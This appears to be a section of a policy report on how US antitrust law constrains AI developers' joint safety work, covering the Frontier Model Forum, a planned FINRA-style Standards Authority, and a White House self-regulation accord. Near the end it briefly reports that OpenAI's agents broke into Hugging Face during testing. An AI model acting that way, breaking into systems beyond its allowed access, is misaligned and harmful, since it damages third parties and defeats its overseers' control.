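US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their possible benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the ways an agreement might improve it, for example by making products easier to compare.

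A safety motive does not automatically make an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably prevents the authorities from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety.

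The table is a rough guide to how US law might treat agreements between AI developers. The treatment would depend heavily on the details of each agreement.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about jailbreaks and attacks | Low | Companies still compete on products and prices |
| Define common terms and voluntary tests | Low if the process is fair | Customers can compare products more easily |
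| Make a minimum test compulsory before any member releases a model | Moderate | The test may improve safety but could keep rivals out |
| Refuse to deal with a company that fails the test | High | This could amount to a group boycott |
| Pause training or delay releases together | High | Competitors would jointly limit what they supply |
| Agree on prices | Very high | Price-fixing is illegal whatever the motive |

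Companies can use even a voluntary safety standard to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential fire-safety code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from antitrust liability. Closed AI developers might commit a similar abuse by writing a standard that even safe open-weight models could never meet.

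These rules limit what the Forum can ask of its members. It can recommend a test and let each company decide whether to use it, but it would take a serious legal risk if it asked all six to promise each other a pause, or to stop doing business with a developer that refused. This may partly explain why its guidance so often uses "may" and "where appropriate", but it does not fully excuse the vagueness. Standards bodies in other industries publish exact requirements that companies are free to ignore. The Forum could likewise state precisely what a model must pass to meet its standard without stopping members from releasing models that fail.

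#### Whether AI companies need an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Senators Banks and Schiff had proposed a much narrower exemption for sharing threat information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

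The wider request met a hostile response. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that regulation would protect the companies already in the market by keeping newcomers out, and that an exemption would add to this protection by letting those companies compete less with each other. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the wider administration took a similar view. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

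This criticism is much more convincing against a joint slowdown than against sharing warnings. If six companies all delayed their next models, they would save money and face less pressure from each other, whether or not the public became safer. Telling each other about a jailbreak would leave them with just as much reason to compete.

Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One established option is for companies to ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, saying whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The letter offers some reassurance, but a rival could still sue. Most experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many wanted this kind of guidance. One pointed to a long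 history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another doubted that today's antitrust agencies would handle the task well.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation to test leading AI models before release. He wrote that its funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" because it would need expert staff and a great deal of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Forum's $3 million a year could not pay for such an organisation.

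OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The talks had started before Amodei's public call for a slowdown, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. The companies were modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers.

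Government oversight was part of the original plan. Stan writes that it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. The three companies apparently would have preferred government oversight, but they went ahead without it.

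#### What the new body would do

The tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, became public on 24 September. The working group wanted the Authority to:

- support testing by third parties before companies deploy their models
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certify independent auditors

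The Forum has already published guidance on subjects that overlap with several of these jobs, but the new body could demand more. For instance, a rule on incident reporting could specify which incidents count and how soon a company must report them, details the Forum has left to others.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government centre that already does some testing. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough. The group had also not settled the membership rules, and Stan notes that nobody had set out any enforcement powers.

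Possible leaders included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, President Biden's former science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and President Trump's former AI adviser Sriram Krishnan. The group also considered Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, according to 李. Christiano would bring expertise, but he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, which would tie him to a company under review. The group had not yet approached some of these people. By early December there was no public sign of a launch or a chief executive.

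#### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with these companies and might have to pay for tests they designed. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or limit supply. The word fits a joint slowdown fairly well but a testing body less well, unless the founders use the tests to keep others out of the market or slow them down.

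The plan partly supports his worry about who takes part. The Authority would write the standards that decide which models need evaluation, but the working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, which would initially spare them the cost of testing. If their models later reached the threshold, though, they might have to meet standards their competitors had written without them. Some people in the industry feared this would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

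#### What it shows about the Forum

Three of the Forum's founders could have tried to give it stronger powers, but they planned a separate organisation. This suggests they did not think the Forum could do the job as it stands. They might have wanted leaders who did not work for the companies, or a much larger budget. They may also have doubted that all six members would agree, given Zuckerberg's opposition to a government-backed body. A more favourable explanation is that they wanted to keep the Forum for confidential discussion and put enforcement elsewhere. Both explanations imply that the Forum's three most experienced members saw a need it was not meeting.

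It is less clear that a new body would meet that need. A person who worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up new organisations, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's history makes this warning plausible, since its founders presented it in 2023 as a way to develop standards for frontier AI.

#### The White House accord

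Within a week of the news about the Authority, on 29 September, President Trump signed a different voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The accord allows for the promised steps to be turned into law later.

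The accord includes xAI and Nvidia, which are outside the Forum. It also makes the Authority's plan to certify auditors more important. If the audited companies funded the body that approves auditors, they might prefer it to approve lenient ones. An independent board could reduce this danger, as could a rule that companies must change auditors every few years.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the accord and urged Congress to legislate. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as calling big technology companies' self-regulation "a proven failure". The FTC had just opened an investigation into whether AI companies had deceived or harmed consumers. Such investigations could give voluntary promises some force, because a company that publicly claims to follow a standard but doesn't may be deceiving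 its customers. But Khan doubted that the FTC would act independently of the president.

In early October Trump also created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and made Ferguson one of its four leaders. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it could not supervise an industry regulator the way a government agency supervises FINRA.

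### FINRA's powers and the planned Authority

FINRA is a private organisation that gets much of its power from the law. Almost every US firm that trades securities for the public has to join it. FINRA can inspect these firms, demand their records, and fine, suspend or expel them. It can also bar an individual from working for any member, which usually ends that person's career as a broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

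| | FINRA | The planned Authority | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers serving the public | Undecided | Voluntary, with an entry test |
| Control over rules | The SEC must approve most changes | No government oversight in the September plan | The member companies |
| Inspections | Routine and unannounced examinations | Support for outside tests; its own testing undecided | None in the membership criteria |
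| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans | Not set out | None in the membership criteria |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then a federal court | Not set out | None, since it imposes no penalties |

An AI company that disliked a penalty from the Authority could leave and keep selling its models, because membership would be voluntary, whereas a broker must belong to FINRA to trade with the public. The founders would then have to rely on bad publicity, or persuade customers and insurers to insist on membership. The latter could work, but it would increase the risk to small developers, who might lose business because they could not afford to join.

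The SEC also protects firms from unfair treatment by FINRA. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Under the September plan, a developer that failed one of the Authority's tests would be unable to appeal to a government agency, even if its competitors had designed the test.

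Government supervision also reduces the antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court found that this broke antitrust law, partly because no agency had the power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates because the SEC actively supervised them. If the AI companies went ahead without government oversight, they would lose this legal protection as well as credibility, and they might have to keep the Authority's penalties weak to stay within the law.

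Even a regulator with FINRA's powers can miss serious misconduct. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business largely outside their jurisdiction. The Authority could similarly miss problems if it checked only finished products, because harm can occur during testing, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

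The founders could also copy the way FINRA protects smaller firms. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, and it reserves three seats for small firms and three for large ones. A similar board would give companies such as Cohere a vote on the tests they might one day have to pass, and prevent the three founders from setting the rules alone.
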